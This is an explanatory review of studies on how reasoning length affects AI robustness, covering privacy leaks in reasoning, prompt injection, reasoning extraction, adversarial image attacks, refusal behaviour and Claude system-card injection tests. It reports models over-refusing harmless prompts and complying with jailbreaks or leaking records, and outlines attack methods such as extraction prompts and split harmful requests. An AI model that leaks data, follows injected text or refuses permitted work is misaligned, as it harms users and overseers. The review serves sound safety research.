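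Green and colleagues' findings suggest why the danger might come early in the reasoning. They read 100 pieces of reasoning that contained private data and classed 74.8% of the leaks as plain recollection. When asked about the user's age, for example, the model writes it down as it begins to consider whether to share it. The question triggers this, and the number of tokens that follow has little to do with it. When they raised the budget from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share of reasoning with private data in it rose by 12.35 percentage points on average. At their natural length, the same models had private data in about 54% of their reasoning. With a constant risk per token, that would imply a rise of nearly 60 points over the same range. The comparison is rough, because the natural length varies and the budget test used fewer profiles, but the gap is large.

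In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) measured how much personal data from the prompt reappeared in the reasoning and the answer. A larger reasoning budget raised this leakage in some model families and lowered it in others. It can lower leakage only if it changes what the model writes, not just how much. An effort setting learned in training may well change what the model writes, so the result for budget forcing does not necessarily apply to it.

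*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* describes its law as "theoretically motivated" in its NeurIPS abstract and as "intuitively motivated" in another version. The second description is better because the argument depends on an untested minimum risk.

### When a bad token does harm

The researchers themselves caution that a lower score on the reasoning need not mean a practical danger. It depends on what the attacker wants.

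In prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change the model's answer or action. A model may answer the planted question in its thinking, then decide to ignore it and complete the user's task. Its reasoning then fails the test even though the attack didn't work. Jia and colleagues observed something similar in banking tasks where the model sometimes complied with the injection and sometimes resisted it from the same starting point. In nearly half of the runs where it resisted, the model discussed the injection in its reasoning, usually early on. The steepest fall in the study, from about 90% to below 20%, therefore comes from the test where a fall matters least.

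An attacker who can read the reasoning learns a secret as soon as it appears there, even if the model then refuses to reveal it. With harmful requests, the reasoning may contain usable instructions even if the answer is a refusal. How often it does is a separate question, since a model can discuss a dangerous subject at length without giving useful details.

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) shows that checking only a model's answers can miss leaks in its reasoning. The tests simulate services such as a hospital's patient portal. The model's instructions contain the invented records of three people and forbid it to give anyone another person's data. The user then asks for someone else's record, either directly or by a trick, such as quoting a wrong social security number and asking the model to correct it. Qwen3 8B leaked data in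 55% of its answers with thinking off and 42% with thinking on. Counting leaks in the reasoning as well raised the second figure to 65%. Turning thinking on would therefore reduce leaks to users if the hospital hid the reasoning, but increase them if it displayed the reasoning.

Results vary widely between models. Thinking raised the share of answers with leaks from 69% to 79% in Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model, and raised its total leak rate to 87%. Google's Gemma 4 31B exposed a record in only 3% of its replies with thinking on. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) reports a milder version of the Qwen result. Across four models, reasoning lowered leakage in final answers from 89.4% to 81.4%, but some sensitive conclusions appeared only in the reasoning.

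The answers may also have improved partly because the models became more reluctant to share data in general. In the budget test by Green and colleagues, answers became 9.85 points more private as the budget rose from 175 to 1,050 tokens, but two of the three models also became less willing to share data that the task required, by 7.8 and 3.5 points. An assistant that withholds a patient's medication history from the doctor is more private but less useful.

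### Why hiding the reasoning is not enough

Hiding the reasoning, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly did when the study appeared, stops an ordinary user from directly reading a secret there. It doesn't protect against actions the model takes while it thinks.

Some models can call tools, such as a search engine or a payment service, in the middle of their reasoning. The call takes effect at once, so the model cannot undo it by reaching a better conclusion later. The Princeton-led researchers tested this risk with 750 examples containing text planted to trigger a particular function. Phi-4-reasoning made no unsafe calls at a budget of 100 tokens, but its robustness fell to about 87% at 8,000. The open models could not natively call tools while reasoning, so the researchers prompted them to write calls in a set format. The experiment shows that the danger is possible, but its figures do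 not carry over to agents in deployed products, which are trained to use tools and have additional safeguards.

Models can also reveal hidden reasoning. In a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan AI, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Green and colleagues attacked open models by adding a line to the prompt that asked the model to repeat anything in its context that began with a typical opening of its reasoning, such as "Okay". In 24.7% of cases on average, this revealed at least one more item of private data than a request for the system prompt did. Even without an attack, the models continued reasoning in the answer itself 5.55% of the time.

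Some systems keep earlier reasoning in the conversation, where a later question can bring it out. Otroshi Shahreza tested this by removing another person's record after the first reply, so that it survived only in the earlier reasoning, and then asking what the model had found. In 57 conversations, Olmo 3 7B Think had leaked data in its first reasoning but not in its first answer. It repeated part of the record in 8 of them when asked. Ahrend and colleagues also count people with access to stored logs or debugging tools among the possible attackers, and these people can see the reasoning even when it is hidden from customers.

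A refusal can itself reveal private information. When asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B with thinking on refused for 75% of people with a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of people without one. For most of the other people without a diagnosis, it simply answered "no". The model looked up the diagnosis in its reasoning before deciding whether to refuse, so an attacker who never sees the reasoning can still learn a lot from the refusal or answer. A filter that searches the answer for names and numbers would miss this leak.

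Telling the model to keep secrets out of its reasoning has not worked well. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, this instruction did not significantly reduce hidden leaks in any model. Green and colleagues asked models to use placeholders such as "name" for personal details, and most did so in about 1% of cases or fewer. When the researchers replaced the details automatically before the model answered, privacy improved by 3.13 points on average, but usefulness fell by 8.13.

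*Leaky Thoughts* thus points to a failure to follow instructions inside the reasoning, and *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) proposes training models directly to follow such instructions. The training examples contain nothing about privacy and instead use instructions such as reasoning in the voice of Albert Einstein. The theory is that a model that learns to follow instructions about its reasoning will also follow one to protect personal data. A simpler precaution for a hospital portal is to load only the records that the logged-in patient may see, because the model cannot leak records it never received, however long it reasons.

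### Who chooses the length

In all the budget tests, the researchers set the length of the thinking and left the attack unchanged. A provider does the same when it sets the effort before it knows what a request contains. Attackers can also lengthen the reasoning. Nolan reported in *AI reasoning models that can 'think' are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks* (2025) that when they did, jailbreaks succeeded more often as the reasoning got longer.

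As with the unusually long thinking in the o1 tests, the length itself may not be the cause. An attacker who wants longer reasoning has to change the prompt, and the added material may distract the model or make the harmful request harder to notice.

A provider might respond by capping the length of the reasoning, but a model that uses all its tokens on the attacker's distraction then has to answer before it has checked the request against its rules. In the injection test, QwQ-32B was least robust when the cap cut off its reasoning after 100 tokens. A higher cap leaves more room for the check, but it also leaves more room for the distraction.

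A company that runs an open-weight model as an agent or a customer-service assistant controls the thinking budget, and longer thinking can protect the model against injection and extraction. But someone who wants forbidden information can download the same model and set the budget themselves or switch the thinking off, so the provider's effort setting does not constrain them.

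## Why extra thinking helps some models more: the link to earlier robustness training

In OpenAI's tests, longer thinking protected models far more against planted text than against altered photographs or optimised vectors. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (October 2025), by McDonald, Lei and colleagues, most of them at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, offers an explanation. Their Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) holds that the closer the components of attacked data are to a model's training data, the more inference-time compute adds to the model's robustness. They therefore expect a model that already resists an attack fairly well to gain more from extra compute than one that does not.

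This would explain the o1 results. Planted text consists of ordinary words, which every language model has been trained on, while a vector 1,000 times the normal size is unlike anything in its training. But the paper's experiments all use images, so applying the hypothesis to text is a plausible extension.

### Familiar parts in a new combination

The proposed mechanism is compositional generalisation, the ability to handle a new combination of familiar parts. A child who knows what "blue" and "cube" mean can fetch a blue cube without ever having seen one, but a child who never learned "blue" won't know which cube to bring, however long they think.

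A model facing an attacked image has to combine two parts, the altered picture and the instruction to resist the attack. A model with adversarial training has seen altered pictures and has learned to follow instructions, though it wasn't trained on this particular one. If it can combine the two, extra compute helps it apply the instruction. An ordinary model hasn't been trained on altered pictures, so it may be unable to apply the instruction to them.

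McDonald and colleagues illustrate this with an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. A model without adversarial training described it as "a colorful abstract representation of a person swimming". The researchers gave this description, without the picture, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked for a label. Claude chose "seashore", whether it thought briefly or had a budget of 16,000 tokens. When given a robust model's description, which mentioned a black bird, Claude chose "redshank" with little thinking and "American coot" with more. Across all 200 pictures, longer thinking did not help with the non-robust model's descriptions, because they had already lost the information Claude needed.

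### Three models with different amounts of robustness training

The main experiments compare three versions of LLaVA-v1.5, an open vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images). Its vision encoder turns each image into vectors that the language model processes along with the text. Standard LLaVA uses an encoder called CLIP and has had no adversarial training.

For the middle version, FARE-LLaVA, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, retrained only the encoder. They wanted its output for an altered picture to stay close to what the original encoder produced for the unaltered one. For a picture $x$, the training minimises

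$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $\phi$ is the new encoder, $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ the original, and $z$ any altered picture whose colour values all lie within $\varepsilon$ of those in $x$. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so $\varepsilon = 2/255$, the size McDonald and colleagues chose for this model, allows a change of two steps. The retraining took about 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP. With this encoder, LLaVA's accuracy on a test of questions about photographs fell from 74.5% to 71.7% without an attack, and rose from zero to 23.0% under an attack of up to 4/255.

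Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, went much further with Delta2-LLaVA. They trained a new encoder from scratch on attacked images from a web-scale collection, which took about a week on a large cluster of Google TPUs. They then attacked the images again while teaching the combined model to answer questions, which took another day and a half on 32 graphics processors. The version used in these experiments was trained on changes of up to 8/255. In a similar test, also at 4/255, it answered 61.0% of questions correctly, against 0.3% for standard LLaVA. Bartoldson and Kailkhura, who co-wrote the RICH paper, also worked on this model.

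### White-box attacks with a rule in the prompt

The researchers attacked these models with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard white-box method. At each step, the attacker calculates which small change to every pixel would make a chosen wrong answer more likely, makes those changes, and pulls back any pixel that has moved further from its original value than the attack budget allows. The researchers ran each attack for 100 steps, with budgets of 16/255 and 64/255, or about 6% and 25% of the colour range.

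One task asks for the colour of a soccer ball, and the attacker wants the answer "Gold". The defensive prompt tells the model to trust the text if the picture conflicts with it, then states that a red soccer ball sits in the grass. The researchers increased the compute by repeating that statement up to five times. This makes the model process a longer prompt rather than think for longer, which at least avoids the risk of its reasoning leaking secrets. The table gives the average number of steps before the attack succeeded, over four pictures with questions on colour, shape and texture.

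| Model | 16/255, no rule | 16/255, rule and five statements | 64/255, no rule | 64/255, rule and five statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LLaVA | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | no success | no success | 25.4 | 63.2 |

At the larger budget, the same addition to the prompt delayed the attack by about one step on standard LLaVA and by 38 steps on Delta2-LLaVA. Successful attacks on standard LLaVA looked like noise over an intact ball, while attacks on Delta2-LLaVA that aimed for the answer "Cube" gave the ball corners. When the prompt included the rule, the attacker had to make the ball look even more like a cube.

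Much of the gain came from stating the rule once, which raised the average for Delta2-LLaVA from 25.4 to 50.8 steps. Four more statements raised it to 63.2. The standard errors were eight to ten steps. The prompt also contains the right answer, which a provider couldn't supply without knowing what a customer's picture shows. The experiment therefore shows that a robust model can obey a rule under attack, but not that a deployed model would gain as much.

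To check whether any added text would have the same effect, the researchers replaced the statement with random tokens. The number of steps for Delta2-LLaVA still rose, from 15.5 to between 18 and 37.5, but without a steady trend. The check used one picture and two runs, so it doesn't rule out some effect from prompt length alone.

Another experiment put a written insult into a picture of baseball players and used PGD at 16/255 to try to make the model repeat it. It measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model assigns the insult a lower probability. Adding a rule to ignore text in the picture raised the loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1 for Delta2-LLaVA but hardly changed it for FARE-LLaVA. On standard LLaVA, the attack succeeded only when the rule was present.

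But the researchers had also written the start of the model's answer, a correct description of the players. Without that opening, the rule had little effect on any model. With random tokens in its place, the loss for Delta2-LLaVA rose only from 11.3 to 12.3. They take this as support for RICH, because only a model that can interpret the rule could detect that the description already satisfies it and stop there. It also means the protection depended on a good answer already being there.

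### Shrinking the attack budget

Besides differing in adversarial training, Delta2-LLaVA has a larger encoder than the other two models, trained on different data. The encoder's size or data might explain why it gained more. Keeping the model fixed and changing the attack is therefore a better test. If RICH is right, FARE-LLaVA should gain more when the altered pictures are closer to those it trained on.

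With the rule and five statements, the attack on FARE-LLaVA took 2.5 more steps at an attack budget of 64/255 and 8.4 more at 16/255. The encoder, the language model and the prompts were the same at both budgets, so they can't explain the difference.

The result is less decisive than it looks. The proportional gain was 37% at the larger budget and 45% at the smaller one, where the standard error was about seven steps. A repetition with slightly different wording and twice as many runs showed a clearer difference, with gains of 11% at the larger budget and 76% at the smaller one, though the figures at the larger budget fluctuated as the number of statements rose. A smaller budget also weakens the attack, which matters because even a useful rule has little measurable effect when an attack succeeds in seven steps whatever the prompt contains.

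Shrinking the budget made little difference for standard LLaVA. Even at 8/255, the rule and five statements only raised the average from 6.0 to 10.0 steps. This is consistent with RICH if 8/255 is still too far from the clean pictures the model was trained on. But the researchers have no separate measure of distance from the training data, so they cannot say in advance how small the budget would need to be.

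The attacks may also have been weaker than necessary. The step size was 0.1, while a budget of 16/255 is about 0.06. If both figures are on the same scale, a single step exceeds the whole budget. Wang and colleagues used a stronger version of PGD with 5,000 steps at 16/255 and made Delta2-LLaVA produce an exact sentence in two of 60 cases (3.3%). "No success" in the table therefore means only that this attack did not succeed within 100 steps.

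### Written reasoning and ready-made attacks

The researchers then returned to the altered photographs on which o1-v had done poorly. The alterations are black-box attacks with a perturbation size of 16/255, made using other models and effective on many. Each model chose one of 30 labels, either answering immediately in at most five tokens or first describing the picture in up to 500 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct labels.

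| Model | Unaltered, at once | Unaltered, with reasoning | Altered, at once | Altered, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LLaVA | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

If every wrong label counts as a success for the attacker, reasoning cut the attack success rate from 62% to 55.5% on standard LLaVA and from 38% to 27% on Delta2-LLaVA. McDonald and colleagues report a benefit for the two robust models but none for standard LLaVA, using a strict significance threshold of 0.01. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the reduction for standard LLaVA is also significant. It is 4.5 points smaller than the reduction for Delta2-LLaVA, but that difference has a margin of error of about ten points, estimated from the published p-values.

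The overall pattern is more persuasive. In standard LLaVA, the attack roughly halved the benefit of reasoning, from 12.5 points to 6.5. Two much larger models without adversarial training lost a similar amount on a harder version with 1,000 labels. The benefit fell from 10.5 points to 5 for Qwen-2.5-VL-72B and from 5 points to 0.5 for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B. Neither robust model lost any of the benefit, so size alone evidently did not make up for the lack of adversarial training.

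Unlike o1, none of these models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The ICLR 2026 version of *Get RICH or Die Scaling* adds a model that can reason at length, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, and uses budget forcing to control how long it reasons. Longer reasoning improved the model's robustness little at first, but significantly after the researchers retrained its vision encoder with the FARE method. This test compares the same model before and after adversarial training, so it addresses the objection about different encoders better than the LLaVA comparison can.

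### Other explanations

Delta2-LLaVA scored almost the same on altered and unaltered pictures, with or without reasoning, so the ready-made attack had no visible effect on it. Reasoning therefore improved its score on altered pictures by making it better at naming objects. The simplest reading of these results is that adversarial training keeps the picture legible, and reasoning then helps as it would with any legible picture. This is compatible with RICH but does not require the model to apply a defensive rule, and only the white-box tests had an explicit one.

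Researchers also disagree on which part of a model resists the attack. The coot example suggests that it is the vision encoder, the only part FARE retrains. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) examined models layer by layer on 200 photographs and located the resistance in the language model, which amplified the corrupted signal for some pictures and suppressed it for others. If this is right, retraining the encoder may not be the only way to make extra compute useful.

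Written reasoning may also help for a reason unrelated to training data. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason in a few vectors instead of text, and suggests that a model that writes out its steps can reconsider an early misleading signal. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a robot-control model that reasoned in vectors completed none of its tasks under a ten-step PGD attack, while two others, one of which reasoned in text, performed far better. RICH by itself does not predict that the form of reasoning matters.

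Reasoning also doesn't always help a model interpret images. *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs* (2025) found that the thinking versions of two smaller InternVL-3.5 models did worse than the non-thinking versions, and that long reasoning rarely corrected mistakes on images unlike the training data. The tests of reasoning length involved no attacker, but under RICH, reasoning should help least on images like these.

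### What each kind of compute is worth without the other

Training compute and inference-time compute are complements if each helps more when the other is present. In the white-box test at 64/255, adding the rule and five statements to standard LLaVA delayed the attack by 1.2 steps, and replacing the model with Delta2-LLaVA delayed it by 19.2. Doing both delayed it by 57, nearly three times the sum. The effect was much smaller on the ready-made attacks, where reasoning alone added 6.5 points of accuracy to standard LLaVA, light adversarial training alone added 18, and the two together added 27.5. That is only three points more than the sum and well within the noise.

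Extra thinking time did not make up for a lack of adversarial training on either test. FARE-LLaVA got more altered pictures right with five tokens than standard LLaVA did with up to 500. The provider pays for the retraining once but pays for the extra tokens on every request. Where attacks on images are a real concern, it is cheaper to make the encoder robust first and then decide how much reasoning to add.

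Adversarial training still lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, as it usually does. Without reasoning, FARE-LLaVA scored eight points below standard LLaVA on these pictures. Reasoning raised its accuracy to 71.0%, slightly above standard LLaVA without reasoning but 11 points below standard LLaVA with reasoning. A provider can thus use inference-time compute to recover some of the accuracy lost to robustness training, but its model will still be less accurate than a non-robust one that reasons equally long.

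More adversarial training does not always solve the problem either. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. According to Wang and colleagues, adversarial training already often adds five to ten times the computation, which is why earlier attempts to make CLIP robust used only light retraining.

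The InternVL experiments also show that training compute and inference compute can partly replace each other. When the researchers retrained the model's encoder at a budget of 4/255, it did better on altered pictures with a single token of reasoning than versions retrained at larger budgets, but it did worse on unaltered pictures and gained less from further reasoning. They suggest that training had already provided most of the improvement that reasoning could have added. At every setting that preserved ordinary accuracy, the model could still gain from more reasoning. The retraining ran on one machine with four H100 GPUs, so a developer could try several settings, but nobody has yet published such a test on a frontier model.

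## Whether the thinking itself produces the refusal: tests from 2026

In the 2025 tests, longer thinking often made little difference to how models handled harmful requests. Researchers attributed this to ambiguous policies. Another possibility is that a model decides whether to refuse while reading the request, and its thinking only puts that decision into words.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested whether thinking itself produces refusals in four open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They took 2,500 harmful prompts from collections of ready-made adversarial prompts, because the safer models already refused most of the plainer requests in standard tests. They did not adapt attacks to the models or set out to study jailbreaks directly. Another 2,885 prompts are harmless but sound dangerous,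 as a question about killing a frozen computer program might. Four classifiers voted on whether each final answer was a refusal. Refusing a harmless prompt counts as over-refusal, which is more common here than in ordinary use because these prompts are meant to provoke it.

### A decision readable at the first token

As a language model processes each token, it computes a vector that reflects what it has read so far. Ri and colleagues took this vector at the first token of the thinking and trained a probe, a linear classifier, to predict from it whether the final answer would be a refusal. On prompts outside the probe's training data, its balanced accuracy was between 76% and 88%, depending on the model and the type of prompt. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on refusals and the accuracy on other answers, so guessing gives 50%.) The first word alone was almost no help in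 predicting refusal. Probes applied to the prompt predicted refusal poorly until the last few tokens, then much better. Refusal can therefore often be predicted once the model has read the request, before it has written any thinking.

The thinking may still matter even if the probe predicts the outcome well. The probe may detect how alarming a request looks, which would predict the outcome even if the model then weighed the request properly. Ri and colleagues also accept that some requests are clear enough to decide at once.

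They therefore cut each model's thinking at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, using eight pieces of thinking per prompt, and drew eight answers from every cut. They measured disagreement among the eight answers as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share that refuse. This is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. At the 20% cut, the average was already below 0.2 for every model. An average of 0.2 would result if a little under half of the sets of eight answers had one dissenting answer and the rest had none.

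This measure compares answers drawn from the same cut. If the model answered directly from the cut, as the description suggests, the measure does not show whether the full thinking would have changed the answer. A model could lean firmly towards refusal early on and firmly towards compliance at the end.

### Changing the amount of thinking

A comparison with thinking switched on and off addresses this better. The researchers drew 32 answers per prompt in each mode and recorded whether the majority complied or refused. Depending on the model and the type of prompt, 70% to 97% of prompts had the same result in both modes. Where thinking changed the result, it mostly made Qwen, Olmo and Phi more compliant, so they answered more harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. It had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-20B. None of the four models improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering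 harmless ones. Cutting the thinking to a fraction of its usual length gave similar results, and forcing a model to keep thinking after it would normally stop changed little.

Thinking often looks like deliberation even when it has no effect. Three frontier models labelled each sentence of the thinking as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of thinking traces contained at least one swing from one side to the other. For every swing, the researchers sampled 100 answers from the point just before it and 100 from the point just after. Between 71% and 92% of swings made no statistically significant difference, and about three-quarters occurred when at least 95% of the answers already went the same way. But swings that did have an effect nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text suggested, so real deliberation does occur in these models, though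 rarely.

### Harmful requests that the model has to piece together

In most of those prompts, a model can find the harmful purpose in the request. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) made it harder to find by splitting each of 100 harmful requests into two, three or four incomplete facts and scattering these through up to 64,000 tokens of text from books. Each prompt ended with a neutral question asking for the complete procedure. The treasure-hunt answer in the museum example could be split the same way, with the room on one page and the shelf on another.

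At the longest text length, 15 models gave safe responses 95% of the time on average when the text contained the whole request, but only 42% of the time when they had to piece it together. The models could usually combine the facts (GPT-OSS-20B solved 95% to 100% of harmless versions), so difficulty in doing so cannot explain most of the gap.

The researchers then varied the reasoning effort on the two GPT-OSS models. The table gives the share of safe responses to the split requests.

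| Reasoning effort | GPT-OSS-120B, facts only | GPT-OSS-120B, 64,000 tokens | GPT-OSS-20B, 16,000 tokens | Average reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% | 7% | 311 characters |
| Medium | 91% | 40% | 60% | 1,949 characters |
| High | 92% | 63% | 76% | 3,884 characters |

For GPT-OSS-20B, the first 1,638 extra characters of reasoning raised the share of safe responses by 53 percentage points, and the next 1,935 raised it by only 16. The larger model gained almost nothing from high effort when it received only the facts, but gained another 23 points when they were buried in 64,000 tokens. When extra thinking stops helping therefore depends on how well the purpose is hidden. At 64,000 tokens, 37% of the responses were unsafe even at high effort.

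These figures make the models look safer than they are, because a response counts as unsafe only if an automatic judge gives it the maximum score of 5. A response that contains clearly prohibited content but does not fully do what the attacker wanted scores 4 and counts as safe.

Fu and colleagues also classified the failures by reading GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning. The model failed to recognise the harmful purpose in 72.7% of all cases at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. Cases where it gave a warning but complied anyway fell less, from 20.3% to 10.0%, and made up over 40% of the remaining failures. More thinking seems to help the model recognise harmful requests more than it helps it refuse the ones it recognises.

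In one published pair of transcripts, GPT-OSS-20B at low effort lists the steps of the procedure and starts its answer. At high effort, it first plans the same answer, then checks whether its rules allow this by going through what it can recall of them, and refuses. The thinking clearly changes the outcome here, but a single chosen example can't show how often this happens.

### How much of the thinking concerns the rules

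A higher effort setting makes the thinking longer but doesn't determine its subject. *RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the thinking dealt with safety when Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, was given jailbreak prompts at three levels of complexity. The lowest level contains direct requests, the middle one uses devices such as role-play, and the highest uses code, ciphers or tasks with many steps. The last column below is a rough estimate from the published averages and assumes that the thinking was equally long whether the attack succeeded or failed.

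| Complexity | Attack success rate | Average thinking | Safety share when the model refused | Safety share when the attack succeeded | Estimated thinking about safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9% | 371 tokens | 55.1% | 27.2% | 195 tokens |
| Medium | 36% | 712 tokens | 41.9% | 18.7% | 240 tokens |
| High | 58% | 1,096 tokens | 24.8% | 6.4% | 155 tokens |

At every level of attack complexity, the model devoted a larger share of its thinking to safety when it refused. As the attacks became more complex, its thinking tripled in length, but an estimated 150 to 240 tokens, roughly, were still about safety. Nearly all the additional thinking went into working out the task, so the total length of a model's thinking is a poor measure of how carefully it checked a request against its rules.

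The link between the safety share and refusal is weaker evidence than it looks that the thinking produces the refusal. Wei and colleagues counted a sentence as safety reasoning if it contained any of about two dozen strings, including "harm", "risk", "can't" and "cannot". A model that has already decided to refuse will write such sentences, and is likely to write fewer about the task. The decision may therefore produce the high share, as the first-token probe results would suggest.

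Wei and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that complex attacks require more safety reasoning. They treat a prompt as the average of one harmful concept and $k$ harmless ones wrapped around it. If the harmful concept alone produces a refusal signal of strength $\delta$, the whole prompt produces only $\delta/(k+1)$. Each step of thinking that identifies the harmful concept adds $\eta(1-\delta)/(k+1)$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate for how strongly the model responds to its own reasoning. To restore the signal to $\delta$, the number of such steps, $t$, must satisfy

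$$t \ge \frac{\delta}{\eta(1-\delta)}\,k.$$

The safety reasoning needed therefore grows in proportion to the wrapping. But the derivation assumes that every safety step correctly identifies the harmful concept, and in the tests by Fu and colleagues, failing to do so was the models' most common failure at low effort.

### Training a model to think about the rules

RAPO, short for Risk-Aware Preference Optimization, trains a model to begin its thinking with a paragraph about safety. The model first learns this format from worked examples, in which more complex prompts get longer paragraphs. Reinforcement learning then uses two rewards, one for safety reasoning of the right depth for the prompt and one for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The first reward depends heavily on length, because the judge's instructions classify any prompt of more than four sentences as complex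 and require more than eight sentences of safety reasoning for it.

On WildJailbreak, a collection of ready-made jailbreaks, the training cut the attack success rate from 62.3% to 7.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 70.9% to 15.8% for Qwen3-1.7B. The training prompts came from the same project as the test, so similarity between the two may explain some of the improvement. Two automated adaptive attacks still succeeded against the trained 1.7B model 17% and 19% of the time, even though the attacker was only the same small model without this training.

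The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B with each reward separately. After training on the worked examples alone, the attack success rate was 36.1%. It fell to 34.4% with only the reward for safety reasoning added, 22.3% with only the reward for the right response, and 15.8% with both. Rewarding the model for reasoning about safety at the right length did little unless the training also rewarded the right decision. Wei and colleagues did not measure the safety share again after training, so they cannot show that a change in that share caused the improvement. In the last round of training, the judge still rated 76% of the 1.7B model's safety paragraphs as inadequate.

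Ri and colleagues repeated the training on their four models, with three rounds of reinforcement learning instead of ten, and got mixed results.

| Model | Harmful prompts answered, before and after | Harmless prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9%, 34.7% | 6.0%, 35.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6%, 17.7% | 21.2%, 49.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3%, 55.4% | 38.5%, 53.4% |
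| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5%, 44.0% | 44.9%, 67.5% |

They conclude that defences of this kind mostly make models refuse more of everything, which understates the Qwen and Olmo results. Qwen refused harmful prompts 7 points more often than harmless ones before training and 30 points more often afterwards. Olmo's gap grew from 8 to 32 points. A general increase in refusals can widen such a gap, but the size of the change suggests that both models also became better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Phi and GPT-OSS became worse at it, and ended up refusing harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. Possible reasons are that the method had to be adapted to the format of those two models' thinking and that the training was shorter.

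The original evaluation made the cost look smaller because its harmless prompts were easier. On that test, Qwen3-8B's over-refusal rose from 0.8% to 9.6%.

A provider can also prompt a model to think about safety without retraining it. When Ri and colleagues began Olmo's thinking with "Let's think about safety first", the share of harmful prompts it answered fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, but the share of harmless prompts it refused rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. This opening had far more effect than forcing the model to think past its natural stopping point. On Phi, it raised refusals of harmless prompts by 33 points and cut answers to harmful ones by only 15.

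### Where the results conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement between the studies by Ri and by Fu about whether more thinking makes refusal more likely comes from the choice of models. Fu and colleagues varied reasoning effort only on GPT-OSS models, and GPT-OSS-20B was the only model in Ri's study that answered fewer harmful requests with more thinking. Differences in training may explain why it differed from the other models. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* that turning an ordinary chat model into a reasoning model does not by default preserve its refusals.

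The tasks also differ. A model can often recognise an openly harmful request immediately after reading it, but may need to write out some reasoning before it can recognise harm spread across scattered facts. Earlier research cited by Ri and colleagues found that, for ordinary questions, a model's answer is often readable before it starts reasoning when the question is easy, but much less so when it is hard. If refusals work the same way, a first-token probe should predict them less well on the split requests, though neither study tested this.

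Researchers also disagree about when a model decides whether to refuse. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), as Ri and colleagues summarise it, found that many poorly aligned reasoning models recognise a harmful prompt and keep a strong inclination to refuse through most of their thinking, then lose it just before they answer. Longer thinking would not obviously help such a model, because the inclination is lost only at the end.

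Fu and colleagues did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests at each effort level. GPT-OSS-20B solved nearly all the harmless puzzles at its default setting, so it was not refusing everything there, but they did not repeat this check at high effort. In tests by Ri and colleagues, the same model tended to refuse more harmless requests as it thought longer. Some of the safety gained at high effort may therefore come from a general increase in caution. To find out how much, a provider would need to test harmless requests at the same setting.

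## Claude agents with thinking switched on and off

Most of the evidence so far comes from research experiments. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes comparable figures for agents that people use at work. It releases a system card with each major model, describing the tests it ran before the release. The 2026 *System Cards* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February), Opus 4.8 (May) and Opus 5 (July) all give the success rate of prompt injections against each model with thinking on and off.

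The results show the effect of turning thinking on or off, but they can't show how much robustness each extra token of thinking adds, because Anthropic doesn't report how long the models thought in these tests.

### How Anthropic tests its agents

Anthropic tests agents that write code, browse the web, or operate a computer by looking at screenshots and clicking. Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan, attacks the coding and computer-use agents by planting instructions in material they read during their tasks. It combines search and reinforcement learning with ideas from human testers, and gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios.

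The browser test introduced in May instead uses attacks devised by professional red-teamers, people hired to find a system's weaknesses before criminals do. It covers 129 web environments, with ten attempts in each, and a program checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

Every result has two figures: the share of all attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The February and May cards label the first figure "1 attempt" for coding and computer use. In July, Anthropic reported the same numbers for Opus 4.8 as the share of all attempts, so the older "1 attempt" figures are probably averages over all 200 attempts.

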